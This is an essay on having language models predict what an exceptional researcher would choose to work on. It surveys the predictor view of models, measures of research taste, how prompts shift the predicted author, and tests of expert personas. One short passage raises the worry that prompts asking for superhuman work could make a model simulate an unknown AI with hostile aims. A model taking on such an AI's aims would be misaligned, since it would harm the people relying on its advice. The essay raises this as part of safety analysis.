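# Asking language models to predict exceptional researchers as a way to choose research problems

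## Language models as predictors and the idea of asking for a great researcher's choice

One proposed way to choose research problems is to have a language model predict what an exceptional researcher would choose. A language model is a computer program that continues text, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around one. The model's training text includes a great deal of writing by scientists, a few of whom were very good at picking questions that turned out to matter. Under the proposal, someone gives the model the start of a text that such a scientist might plausibly write while deciding what to work on next, and takes the continuation as advice. The prompt deliberately calls for a choice that a person could make, however rare that person is, and never for something that no person could have written.

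It is natural to want help choosing a research problem. Trehan and Chopra (2026) observe in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that AI agents have advanced quickly on research where each attempt can be checked against a metric, but humans still choose the problems those agents target.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give more probability to the token that came next in the training text. To produce text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

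Nothing in this procedure mentions authors or situations, yet good prediction depends on them. A reader who sees only the last few words of a passage may continue it with a three-course menu, having lost the earlier fact that the scene takes place in a bar. That example comes from *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), which treats every document as having a hidden context that changes the probabilities of all its words. If z stands for the hidden context, the ideal prediction is

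p(next token | text so far) = Σ_z p(z | text so far) × p(next token | z, text so far).

The prediction is an average of the predictions that each hidden context would make, weighted by how likely each context is given the text so far.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) isolates this process by leaving out human language. A new small random program generates each training sequence, and the model sees the tokens but not the program. It can predict well only by inferring the hidden "language" from the tokens so far. The ideal predictor weights each possible language by how well it explains those tokens, and as the sequence grows, the true language receives more of the weight.

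One of the hidden causes of ordinary text is its writer. To show this, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Some believe one list of statements (A), some believe another (B), and some believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and contains ten statements. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without telling it who wrote them. A linear classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

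That is about as well as anyone could do. Suppose the two lists are equally long and share nothing, and each token is one statement. An author who believes everything will then write five statements in a row from the same list one time in sixteen, which is the only case where the evidence is misleading. Such authors write a third of the articles, so even perfect inference would go wrong about 2% of the time. Andreas could also control which type of text the network wrote. Setting its starting state to the average for A-type articles produced A-type text 89% of the time.

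Real authors are messier, but large models can sometimes identify them from their writing. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous researcher janus describes giving forum comments to gpt-4-base, a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text, and measuring the probability it assigned to the right name. The probability was about 92% for the essayist Gwern and about 6% for the AI researcher Beth Barnes. Someone replied that Gwern is an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the same forum. The gap matters for any plan that depends on a particular person, because a model can only recognise, and presumably only imitate, people with enough writing in its training data.

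*Preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, an introduction to janus's writings, points out that a model generally lacks the information to identify the one true process behind a text. The model then continues the text as a weighted mixture of possible writers would. The *predicted author* is a convenient name for this mixture, or for the single writer when the text identifies one.

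*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from modelling authors to modelling the world. It treats a language model as a *predictor*, a system that estimates which text would most likely appear in its training data. The procedure that gathered those data works like a camera pointed at the world. People write things, websites publish some of them, a program collects pages and a filter discards some of those pages. A good predictor has to model both the world, which influences what people write, and the camera, which affects what reaches the data.

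Hubinger and colleagues offer the predictor view as a hypothesis about what models do. The alternatives they list include that a model is a loose collection of heuristics, or an agent with its own goals. They find the predictor view plausible for current models but are less sure about post-trained models, which companies have trained further to act as assistants.

### Observations and facts

If a language model is a predictor, a prompt is evidence. *Conditioning* means narrowing what the model predicts by supplying such evidence, usually in a prompt and sometimes through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Hubinger and colleagues describe the effect as "back inference", in which the model infers what states of the world would most likely have produced the text, then predicts what would come next. Evidence about a later time can therefore change what the model infers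 about an earlier one. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. Similarly, if a prompt shows a researcher starting a project and asks for the report one year later, the model has to infer something about the intervening year to predict the report well.

A prompt can supply only observations as evidence, meaning things that could appear in the data, and not facts about how they came to be there. For example, it can show that a page bears a famous scientist's name, but it cannot establish that she wrote the page. Pages that bear her name include her papers, but also interviews edited by a journalist, lecture notes by a student, parodies and misattributions. If she had written nine in ten of these pages, a well-calibrated predictor that had only the name to go on would assign a 90% probability to her being the author and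 divide the remaining 10% among the other sources.

Adding a date, a journal, a list of co-authors and two paragraphs in her known style can raise the probability that she is the author, because each makes other explanations of the text less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on text labelled with its web address and date, so that a prompt could specify both. They add that such a label is still an observation, which could be fake or wrong.

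Hubinger and colleagues also show that a few words in a prompt can greatly change the output. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), GPT-3.5 wrote an essay explaining that no single solution exists, which is a sensible guess at what a page with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is a research group in the field), the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The added words made a more ambitious document more likely, but they say they could not tell whether the the change also drew out the model's best thinking. A prompt for a great researcher's choice has the same weakness, since the response may sound like her without reflecting her judgment.

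### The proposal

Hubinger and colleagues' basic advice is to have the model predict "the most useful possible human outputs". For a research project, someone could split the work into steps that one person can do: read the relevant papers, list open questions, choose one, design an experiment, write the code, analyse the results, decide whether to go on, and write it up. The model then predicts a human doing each step. A competent professional is good enough for most steps, but for "what should we work on next?", the prompt has the model predict an exceptional researcher.

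Splitting the work also has a technical advantage. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when a model reasons step by step, the written steps make the author it predicts more likely to be a good reasoner, and also break one hard prediction into several easier ones, each with its own computation. Both benefits remain if the prompt keeps the model predicting a human reasoner.

*Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, sketches a coarser version for research on AI safety. The user asks the model to predict the next five years of posts on the forum, then the same five years if researchers spent more time on the problems the user thinks most important, and then what those researchers wish they had done instead. Many such runs can happen at the same time. According to the essay, the method should work well if the subject divides into parallel subproblems,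 and much less well if it needs one long chain of thought. If the user tries to extend the chain by presenting five years of predicted research as if it already existed today and asking for five more, the model may attribute the work to something stranger than diligent humans, because so much research appearing overnight is very improbable. The user can still use one answer to phrase the next question, but in a project with several steps, the work shown in the prompt has to look like ordinary work at an ordinary pace.

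### Why choosing the problem resists splitting

Splitting work into pieces works best when someone can check each piece soon after it is done. Broken code often fails within seconds, but flaws in an experiment's design may take weeks to show, and researchers can work on a badly chosen question for years before anyone admits the mistake. *Research taste* is the judgment that guides open-ended decisions like these when no quick test shows which option is right. *Problem selection* is the part of research taste used to choose the question.

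According to Trehan and Chopra, the difficulty is that a researcher must choose a direction before any verifiable objective exists. Citation counts, the usual measure of success, arrive years later and reflect the fame of an author or laboratory as well as the worth of the idea. People who test models on this skill therefore have to rely on human opinion. Trehan and Chopra compare models' choices with the directions that a paper's own authors recommended. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, scores models by their agreement with experienced researchers.

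Using a language model to predict separate ratings of a question's importance, its feasibility and how crowded the area is can provide a useful checklist, but adding up competent ratings does not produce an exceptional choice. The ratings depend on one another. How feasible a question is depends on which version of it one asks, and the version that is easy to answer may be the one that nobody needs answered. Somebody still has to decide how much difficulty a given amount of importance is worth in this case, with these people and this equipment, which is the original problem.

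Asking a model to predict what the researchers would later wish they had done could avoid waiting years for feedback. The answer helps only to the extent that the model can predict how the research would have turned out. If the model is wrong about which experiments would succeed, the regrets it predicts will be wrong in the same way.

Predicting an exceptional author matters at this step because the effects of successive choices compound. Suppose a line of research needs five successive choices of direction, each with a 0.6 probability of being fruitful. The probability that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the probability for each choice rises to 0.8, the probability that all five succeed rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Improving each choice by a third therefore makes complete success about four times as likely.

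These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the choices are independent. If instead one good choice guaranteed the rest and one bad choice ruined them, the probabilities would be 60% and 80%, and the better chooser would be only a third more likely to succeed. If the choices were independent but the researcher noticed each fruitless one and could replace it once, with the same odds, the probabilities would be 42% and 82%, and the better chooser would be about twice as likely to succeed. Taste therefore matters most where mistakes stay hidden for a long time, as they do in problem selection.

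In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) reported that some individuals publish at least fifty times as fast as others. As Zener (1968) restated it, Shockley's explanation also involved multiplication, with output being the product of several "essentially independent factors". Those factors are one person's abilities, whereas the example above multiplies successive choices, so Shockley's work supports the use of multiplication but not the particular numbers.

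### Staying within human ability

Safety is the reason not to ask for a better chooser than any human, even if choices compound like this. Hubinger and colleagues consider it fairly safe to predict text by humans, even very unusual ones, but not text by AI systems, whose aims may be unknown and hostile. If a prompt asks for work beyond any human's ability, the most likely author is an AI, so the model predicts what some unknown AI would write. That prediction could do harm even if the model were no smarter than a person, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person imitating a malign superintelligence as well as they can. They therefore hope to use careful conditioning to reach, but not exceed, what some conceivable human or group of humans could do, a level they call "max human".

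How useful the proposal is under that limit depends on the answers to three questions. How good is the best choice of problem that a human could make? How would anyone know that a model had reached that level, if the results take years? When a prompt names a great researcher, does the model predict her, or someone who writes the way people imagine she would?

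## What research taste is and how much researchers differ in it

Predicting which problem an exceptional researcher would choose is useful only if exceptional researchers choose much better problems than ordinary ones do. Whether they do depends partly on what research taste is, and writers on the subject disagree about that. Some treat it as a skill that people have to different degrees, others as something closer to a personal style.

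LessWrong's *Research Taste*, a short entry on an online forum, treats taste as a skill, defining it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". By this definition, someone whose hunches keep leading to dead ends has bad taste. In *A question of taste*, the cell biologist Mitchison (2013) treats taste more as a style. He likes microscopes, chemistry and the spatial organisation of cytoplasm (the material that fills a cell), and he hopes that young scientists will celebrate their own tastes. Such preferences cannot be wrong in the way a prediction can, but Mitchison thinks they shape a scientist's career as much as skill and luck do.

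### Choosing a problem and choosing the next experiment

*TastyBench*, a 2025 project on measuring taste in language models, distinguishes *strategic taste*, which is choosing what problem to work on, from *tactical taste*, which is choosing how to work on it. A biologist makes a strategic choice when she decides to study cell division, and a tactical one when she gets an odd measurement and has to decide whether to repeat it or move on. The proposal mostly needs strategic taste, because its purpose is to choose problems.

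A researcher can do well at one and badly at the other, as Mitchison's early career shows. He set out to purify centrosomes, which organise fibres called microtubules inside a cell, and to learn how they start the fibres' growth. He purified them, but the methods of the time weren't sensitive enough to identify their components, and the larger question is still open. "Somewhat in desperation", he turned to studying the assay he had been using. He looked at individual microtubules instead of their average behaviour and found that each one grows and shrinks by large amounts. He and Kirschner published the discovery in 1984, and it defined the rest of Mitchison's career.

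As a forecast of which research would be fruitful, his choice of centrosomes was wrong and his choice to look at single microtubules was excellent. But he would not have had that assay if he hadn't chosen centrosomes, so it is hard to call that choice a bad one.

Researchers learn both kinds of taste largely from how their earlier decisions turned out, and they finish far more experiments than projects. Someone who runs two experiments a week has about 500 results to learn from after five years, but may have finished only five projects. Tactical taste therefore tends to develop sooner, and many people feel sure about which projects are good long before they have finished enough of them to justify that confidence.

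Mentors can shorten the wait because they have already watched many projects succeed and fail. A student can predict a mentor's verdict on an idea before hearing it and, if the prediction was wrong, work out why. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah says that taste is probably the hardest research skill to develop, and recommends exercises for developing it. However, a student who learns from a mentor also picks up the mentor's mistakes and personal preferences, and cannot easily tell them apart from good judgment.

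Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, plots problems by feasibility and interest. This identifies a best choice only if one problem is both easier and more interesting than the others. New members of Alon's laboratory must wait three months before committing to a problem, and they use the time to read, discuss and plan, because a week spent choosing can save months or years later. Alon adds that scientists rarely discuss problem choice openly and expect newcomers to learn it by watching their teachers. This can lead people to choose whatever will get them into valued journals and then a permanent job.

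### What can be mistaken for taste

Olah separates taste, which covers picking good problems and good ways to attack them, from technique. Technique includes handling laboratory equipment in chemistry, and training models and programming well in machine learning. Taste and technique are much harder to separate in a person than in a definition.

Suppose a chemist keeps choosing molecules that everyone else thinks are impossible to make, and then makes them. Her choices look inspired, but another laboratory would fail to make most of the same molecules. She may still have taste, since she seems to know exactly what she can do, and few people know that about themselves. But a language model that predicted her choices perfectly would give poor advice to anyone who lacked her technique.

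Luck is harder to rule out than most accounts of great scientists suggest. If 1,000 researchers each had a one-in-ten chance of success with every major choice, on average one of them would succeed three times in a row without any taste. Luck can also come before the choice. In *Conversation with Chen-Ning Yang*, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist says he was extraordinarily lucky to have two professors in wartime Kunming who steered him into young fields that later became major areas of physics. Working in those fields influenced his taste. Someone who knew only his later career might mistake his professors' guidance for his own gift for picking fields.

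Reputation causes a different problem, because it can help a researcher's choice of question succeed. When a famous researcher announces that a question is important, students apply to work on it, funders pay for it and other laboratories join in. The question may then produce results mainly because so many people are working on it. An unknown researcher who chose the same question might have attracted nobody. The choices a researcher made before becoming famous are better evidence of taste, but there are usually few of them.

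Researchers also differ in their preferences. An eminent biologist who builds mathematical models of cells and another who catalogues their parts might each think the other is wasting a career. They might disagree about what the two programmes will discover, in which case at least one of them is wrong. They might agree about that but care about different discoveries. Or each might be right that the other's programme would waste *their own* talents. Their published criticisms of each other would probably be similar in all three cases.

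### Accuracy and values

This raises the question of whether taste is accuracy about a fact, namely which direction will pay off, or partly a matter of what someone wants from research. A simple way to separate the two is to write the worth of a direction as

worth of a direction = Σ (probability of each outcome) × (value of that outcome).

The probabilities are matters of fact, although they depend on who does the work. The values do not have to be the same for everyone. Suppose direction X has a 50% chance of producing a useful instrument, and direction Y has a 5% chance of explaining a disease. Two researchers can agree on both probabilities and still choose differently, and more data about X and Y would not settle their disagreement. A researcher who thinks the explanation would be worth more than ten times as much as the instrument should choose Y, and one who thinks it would be worth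 less than that should choose X.

Even Alon's practical advice depends on values. He notes that a laboratory could aim to publish as many top-quality papers as it can, but he prefers to aim at developing students as scientists and as human beings. A problem that would teach a student a great deal but produce a modest paper is a good choice only under the second aim. Yang's father made a similar judgment when he discouraged his gifted son from mathematics because he thought it was not what China needed.

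If taste is only accuracy in forecasting how research directions will turn out, the top researcher is the one with the best forecasts, and everyone would agree on the ranking if they could see all the outcomes. If taste is partly a matter of values, each set of goals has its own ranking, and a researcher near the top of one may be mediocre on another.

The most useful definition probably combines the two: someone has better taste if their choices would achieve more of a *stated* goal than other people's choices would. Accuracy matters for any goal, because a researcher who badly misjudges feasibility will fail regardless. But a request for a "top" researcher's choice is incomplete unless it includes the goal of the research. Disagreements between expert judges are similarly hard to interpret, because the judges may have different goals in mind.

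### Counting well-cited papers

People who try to measure taste mostly avoid the question of values by counting citations. For Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *A Measure of Research Taste*, taste is a researcher's consistency in producing highly cited work. They want a measure that ranks someone with ten papers of 1,000 citations each above someone with only one such paper, and that also attaches a cost to publishing weak papers. Their measure, CAP, is

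CAP = Σᵢ [Cᵢ − Aᵢ − P ≥ 0].

Here Cᵢ is the number of citations to paper i, Aᵢ is its number of authors, and P is the number of papers the researcher published over five years. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise, so a paper counts if it has at least Aᵢ + P citations. To give papers time to collect citations, the score for 2020 covers papers from 2014 to 2018 and citations up to the end of 2020.

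Every new paper raises the bar for all the others. Suppose a researcher publishes ten papers, each with three authors and 50 citations. The bar is 13, so all ten papers pass and the CAP is 10. A second researcher publishes ten papers like these and 50 more that nobody cites. The bar is 63, so no paper passes and the CAP is 0. The more familiar h-index, which is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, is 10 for both.

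CAP measures something other than how many papers a researcher publishes. Koltun and Hafner looked at the 100 researchers with the highest CAP in each of four fields. Among these researchers, CAP correlated only weakly with the number of papers published (0.24), while the h-index correlated with it very strongly (0.87).

Much of what the measure captures is still not problem selection. A researcher who works on 60 problems and publishes only the ten that succeed gets the same score as one who picked ten good problems to begin with. Scores also depend on which topics are fashionable, as Koltun and Hafner acknowledge. Their top ten computer scientists all work on computer vision, a branch of AI. With a different citation database, the top ten were still all in AI, but only three worked on computer vision. The highest score was 63 in biology and 17 in economics, but the best biologist surely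 doesn't have nearly four times the taste of the best economist.

CAP doesn't reliably measure the gap between top and typical researchers either. The data include roughly 3,000 computer scientists, who were already a highly cited group. The highest score among them was 41, about two-thirds scored 5 or less, and hundreds scored 0. The top score is therefore at least eight times the median, but part of that gap comes from productivity, because a researcher's CAP can't exceed their number of papers.

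### A stable personal factor and luck

In 2016, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from what stays constant about a scientist. Their main results come from 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years, and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last, or any in between. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life.

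One explanation would be that every paper is a draw from the same lottery, so that scientists differ only in how many tickets they buy. That did not fit the data, because scientists with one very highly cited paper tended to have well-cited other papers too. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed

c = Q × p,

where c is the paper's citations, Q is a fixed number for each scientist, and p is a random number that comes from the same distribution for everyone. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. In the model, a scientist with a Q of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the best of them to reach 30 citations on average. With a Q of 10 and as many papers, the best one should reach about 250.

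Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log c = log Q + log p, so the two sources of variation can be compared directly. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p. Both quantities roughly follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, which makes it possible to work out how far a high value is from the median:

| Percentile | Scientist's factor Q, compared with the median | Luck of a single paper p, compared with the median |
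|---|---|---|
| 90th | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 99th | 2.9 times | 9.4 times |
| 99.9th | 4.1 times | 19.7 times |

A one-in-a-thousand physicist gets about four times as many citations per paper as the median physicist, while a one-in-a-thousand stroke of luck multiplies a paper's citations by about twenty. For a single paper, differences between scientists account for about 18% of the variance (0.21 out of 1.14). If one of these top physicists and a median physicist each publish a paper, the median physicist's paper will get more citations about 15% of the time.

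Luck averages out over many papers. With five papers, luck adds a variance of 0.93/5, or about 0.19, to a scientist's average, which is close to the variance of 0.21 between scientists. With 20 papers, it adds only about 0.05. A physicist who publishes several papers a year soon has enough of them for luck to average out, but most people choose a new direction only a few times in a career. If those choices are anywhere near as noisy as papers, even a whole career may include too few of them to measure someone's strategic taste.

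Q could reflect taste in choosing projects, skill in carrying them out, or both, so it can't be treated as a measure of taste alone. Sinatra and colleagues describe each scientist as picking a project at random, with potential p, and then improving on it by the factor Q. Taken literally, this means that scientists are all equally good at picking projects and differ only in what they do afterwards. But the citation data would also fit differences in picking projects, because a scientist who always picked projects with twice the average potential would have the same citation record as one who always picked average projects and doubled their potential. In Northeastern University's *New study*, a news article about the research, co-author Albert-László Barabási describes Q as how good a scientist is at "picking an idea and turning it into a discovery", which covers both taste and execution.

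Q can also include other advantages. In the same article, Sinatra says that it measures how the scientific community perceives someone's output, not the quality of the scientist, and may reflect institution, location and even gender. If taste accounts for a third of the variance in log Q and is independent of the rest, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste would be only about 2.3 times as good as the median, not 4.1 times. But the estimate could also be too low, because the sample leaves out everyone who quit early, and those people may well have had lower values of Q.

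Another puzzle is that Q hardly changes over a career. For 95% of the physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their work was no larger than chance would produce. If researchers learn taste slowly from experience, and taste is a large part of Q, Q should rise. Perhaps taste forms early, as Mitchison believes. Perhaps researchers keep learning, but their fields change quickly enough to make the old lessons less useful. Or taste may be a small part of Q. The citation records do not show which explanation is right.

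Later work also questions whether Q is constant, or even necessary. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes a model in which a person's typical impact rises for a period. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that no talent factor is needed. Studies of misprints that spread between reference lists suggest that authors copy about 80% of citations from other papers. A simple model of random copying contradicts the findings of Sinatra and colleagues, but an extended version can reproduce them. By contrast, *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the model with Q fits careers in the arts significantly better than a purely random one. In that model, people with a single hit song or film typically have a low Q, and their hit is due to luck.

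A model that leaves out talent can fit citation records, so these records are weak evidence of how much researchers differ in talent, and even weaker evidence of how much they differ in taste. The fit does not show that talent is absent.

### The gap that AI forecasters assume

The most direct estimates of how much researchers differ in taste come from people who forecast AI progress. They need these estimates because, in their models, a company that automates research taste gets more out of each experiment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes taste as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. One of its inputs is the ratio of a top researcher's "value per selected experiment" to a median researcher's.

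The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, and it assumes that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. It multiplies taste by the rate at which a company can run experiments. A company whose researchers were all at the 99.9th percentile would therefore progress as fast as a company of median researchers that ran 3.7 times as many experiments. AI 2027, the group's earlier forecast, put the gap between a company's median and best researchers at about 3.

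The figure of 3.7 is close to the 4.1 for physicists, but the two do not support each other much, because the first is for value per experiment and the second is for citations per paper, which also depend on execution and reputation. If a paper's value grew with the square of its citations, a 4.1-fold gap in citations would mean a gap of about 17-fold in value. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also warns that only some of its inputs are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. For the shape of the curve, the forecasters could draw on a survey with just twelve responses. A gap of two to four times looks like a reasonable working estimate, but nobody has measured it by giving many researchers the same decisions and following up the results.

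The estimate also combines strategic and tactical taste, which affects what it implies for a team. The forecasting model averages the taste of a company's researchers. If one member of a 100-person team has a taste of 3.7 and everyone else has a taste of 1, the average is 1.027, so the exceptional researcher adds less than 3%. That is about right if each person chooses only their own experiments. But if the exceptional researcher chooses the direction for all 100 people, and her advantage holds for that kind of choice, the team's progress could be much closer to 3.7 times what it would have been.

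## What a prompt about an exceptional researcher asks the model to predict

If some researchers are several times better than typical ones at choosing research directions, it would be valuable to have a language model predict what one of them would choose. But mentioning such a researcher in a prompt only changes how likely each possible author is. The predicted text still depends on everyone else who might have written a document that begins the same way.

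### A sum over possible authors

The earlier formula for hidden contexts also works for authors. If a stands for a possible author, then

P(text | prompt) = Σ_a P(a | prompt) × P(text | a, prompt).

Here P(a | prompt), the weight of author a, is the probability that a wrote the document, given how it begins. P(text | a, prompt) is the probability that a would continue it with this text.

A prompt can fail because the model gives most of the weight to the wrong people, or because it can't predict what the right person would write even when she gets nearly all the weight. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a fictional character who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed the claim and so been unable to write a character who knew better.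 Similarly, a model that can't tell which experiments are likely to work can't reproduce the choices of a researcher who can, however clearly the prompt identifies her.

The weight on each author, P(a | prompt), depends on how common that author's writing is and on the wording of the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(a) × P(prompt | a). Great researchers write a small share of all documents, so P(a) is small for each of them. To make up for that, the prompt has to be much more typical of them than of other people.

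### Five kinds of prompt

The phrase "world-leading expert", with no name attached, probably points a model mostly to authors who aren't world-leading experts. Suppose that world-leading researchers write one in 1,000 of the documents in a field, and that 20% of their documents and 1% of everyone else's describe the author in those words. Among 100,000 documents, the description then appears in 20 by world-leading researchers and 999 by other people. The real experts get about 2% of the weight, and consultants, keynote speakers and writers of press releases get most of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the description would have to be very rare among other authors to reverse the result. "You are a world-leading expert" may be worse, because people mostly write that sentence in prompts for language models. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a text as a prompt and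 predict how a person would continue writing it.

Naming a living researcher narrows the prediction much further, since most of the weight goes to her and the people who write with or about her. If she has published a lot, the model may predict her subject and style well, but the most probable statement of her plans is one she has already made. She may have described her current programme in dozens of talks and grant summaries, so the model will tend to predict more of it, even if she would privately like to drop it. Her next choice may also depend on results she has read since the training data ended.

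A prompt could instead describe a real researcher in circumstances that never occurred. For example, it could be the opening of a report in which she looks back on ten undisturbed years of work. The hope is that the model will predict choices that no existing document contains. Hubinger and colleagues see this as an advantage of prediction over training a model to imitate particular people, because a predictor can in principle produce the work of people unlike any in its data if the prompt implies that they exist.

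If a prompt describes a researcher who has had ten undisturbed years, the model also has to infer how she came to have them. They could imply a private fortune, a long illness or a quarrel with a university, and each would affect what she chose to do. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt that shows Hubinger leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family. With the added information that he grew up there, it might infer an earthquake. The model may also predict a present-day writer who is inventing the account. When Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for texts from the future, it tended to write from the standpoint of the present. A related model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates.

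A prompt can select authors by their results if it includes evidence of later recognition. For example, it might present a research proposal as a reprint, with its original date, the journal that published the resulting paper, the number of citations and the prize it won. This makes the model more likely to predict successful authors, including some whom nobody would think to name, and less likely to predict people who merely call themselves experts. But people usually write about a prize after someone has won it, so the predicted author may be a historian, or the researcher herself many years later, explaining the choice of problem with hindsight.

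A prompt can include examples of a researcher's past choices, so that the model can infer her judgment from them. It could list several situations, the options she had in each and the one she took. The model would then give more weight to anyone who would have made the same choices, famous or not. Chess models can make this kind of inference. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that learned to predict the moves of chess games. A simple classifier could use the model's internal state to distinguish weak players (rated below 1550) from strong ones (above 2050), and did so significantly better than with an untrained network.

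But chess players make many more choices than researchers do. When the same project tried to estimate players' exact ratings, it used positions from turns 25 to 35, because skill is difficult to judge early in a game. Few researchers choose a new direction 25 times in a career. A list of five choices may show a researcher's subject much more clearly than it shows her judgment, so the model may propose more problems on that subject. Studies of personalisation test how much such examples help.

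### Why success is weak evidence of taste

Prizes and citations are tempting evidence to put in a prompt because they are public and easy to state. But they reflect execution, luck and reputation as well as taste. Suppose that success and taste both follow a bell curve, or more exactly that they have a joint normal distribution, and that the correlation between them is 0.4. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected taste of an author with a given level of success is

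expected taste = 0.4 × success.

Authors who are three standard deviations above average in success, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, are therefore typically only 1.2 standard deviations above average in taste. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Taste at that level is in about the top 12%, which is good but not exceptional. About one in ten of these very successful authors would have below-average taste, and only about one in 40 would be at least as far above average in taste as in success.

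The correlation of 0.4 is only illustrative, because nobody has measured it. On the AI Futures Project's scale, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Taste 1.2 standard deviations above the mean would then be about 1.7 times the median, and taste three standard deviations above the mean would be about 3.6 times. Selecting for success would therefore gain only about a quarter of the improvement over the median that three standard deviations of taste would bring.

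Adding more prizes to the prompt is an inefficient way to raise the author's expected taste. To raise it to three standard deviations above average through success alone, the prompt would have to describe an author 7.5 standard deviations above average in success, and probably no living person is that successful. Less impressive evidence that is more closely correlated with taste works better. If some other record had a correlation of 0.7 with taste, an author only two standard deviations above average on it would have an expected taste 1.4 standard deviations above average. The choices a researcher made before becoming famous might be such a record.

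A prompt that mentions a prize also affects which choice the model predicts, even if every possible author has the same taste. Suppose that 90% of researchers choose a safe problem with a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a major prize, and 10% choose a long shot with a one-in-50 chance. Among 100,000 researchers, the safe problem produces 90 prizewinners and the long shot produces 200. If the prompt says that the researcher won the prize, a good predictor should therefore predict the long shot 69% of the time, even though 98% of the researchers who choose it don't win. The long shot may still be the better choice for someone who cares only about major discoveries, but mentioning the prize makes the model more likely to predict it whether or not the user has that goal.

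Published writing is also limited as evidence of taste because it shows the problems researchers chose and rarely the ones they rejected. Suppose one biologist turns down 20 attractive projects to work on cell division, and another works on it because a supervisor suggested it. They may publish very similar papers. Papers also tend to present the choice of problem as a sensible step toward the result. Mitchison admits that he switched to single microtubules out of desperation, but a paper announcing the discovery would not have needed to mention that. Memoirs, letters, laboratory notebooks and unsuccessful grant applications contain more of the rejected options, but few researchers publish them. A model can therefore learn what great researchers' problems look like without learning how those researchers distinguished them from the alternatives.

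### Experiments with expert personas

Many people begin prompts with a sentence such as "you are an expert in biology". Researchers call this a persona prompt and have mostly tested it on questions with known answers. An early study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), tested 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions and found no reliable benefit. Some personas helped with some questions, but the pattern looked largely random.

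Later results are mixed. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona either helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none when given a persona matched to each question's subfield, such as an expert in ancient history. But with even narrower personas, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

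Luz de Araujo and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the prompts, such as a first name or a favourite colour, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Naming a great researcher may therefore change a model's answers just because the prompt contains a name, so a fair test would compare the researcher's name with the names of several unknown people. The models also did not consistently perform better when the persona had more education or more relevant expertise. They should have done so if they were predicting what writers of different ability would say.

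In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas reduced accuracy on factual questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly worked out the chance that two dice total at least three, but miscounted the outcomes when the prompt described it as a mathematics expert.

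The same personas raised scores on some open-ended tasks, where another language model graded the answers out of ten. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 points on information extraction and 0.60 on science and engineering questions, but lowered them by 0.65 on coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to format, tone and attention to what the user wanted. On the science tasks, for example, the persona gave answers a structure that the grader rated more highly, but added no facts. A persona could likewise make a research proposal more persuasive without changing the choice of problem.

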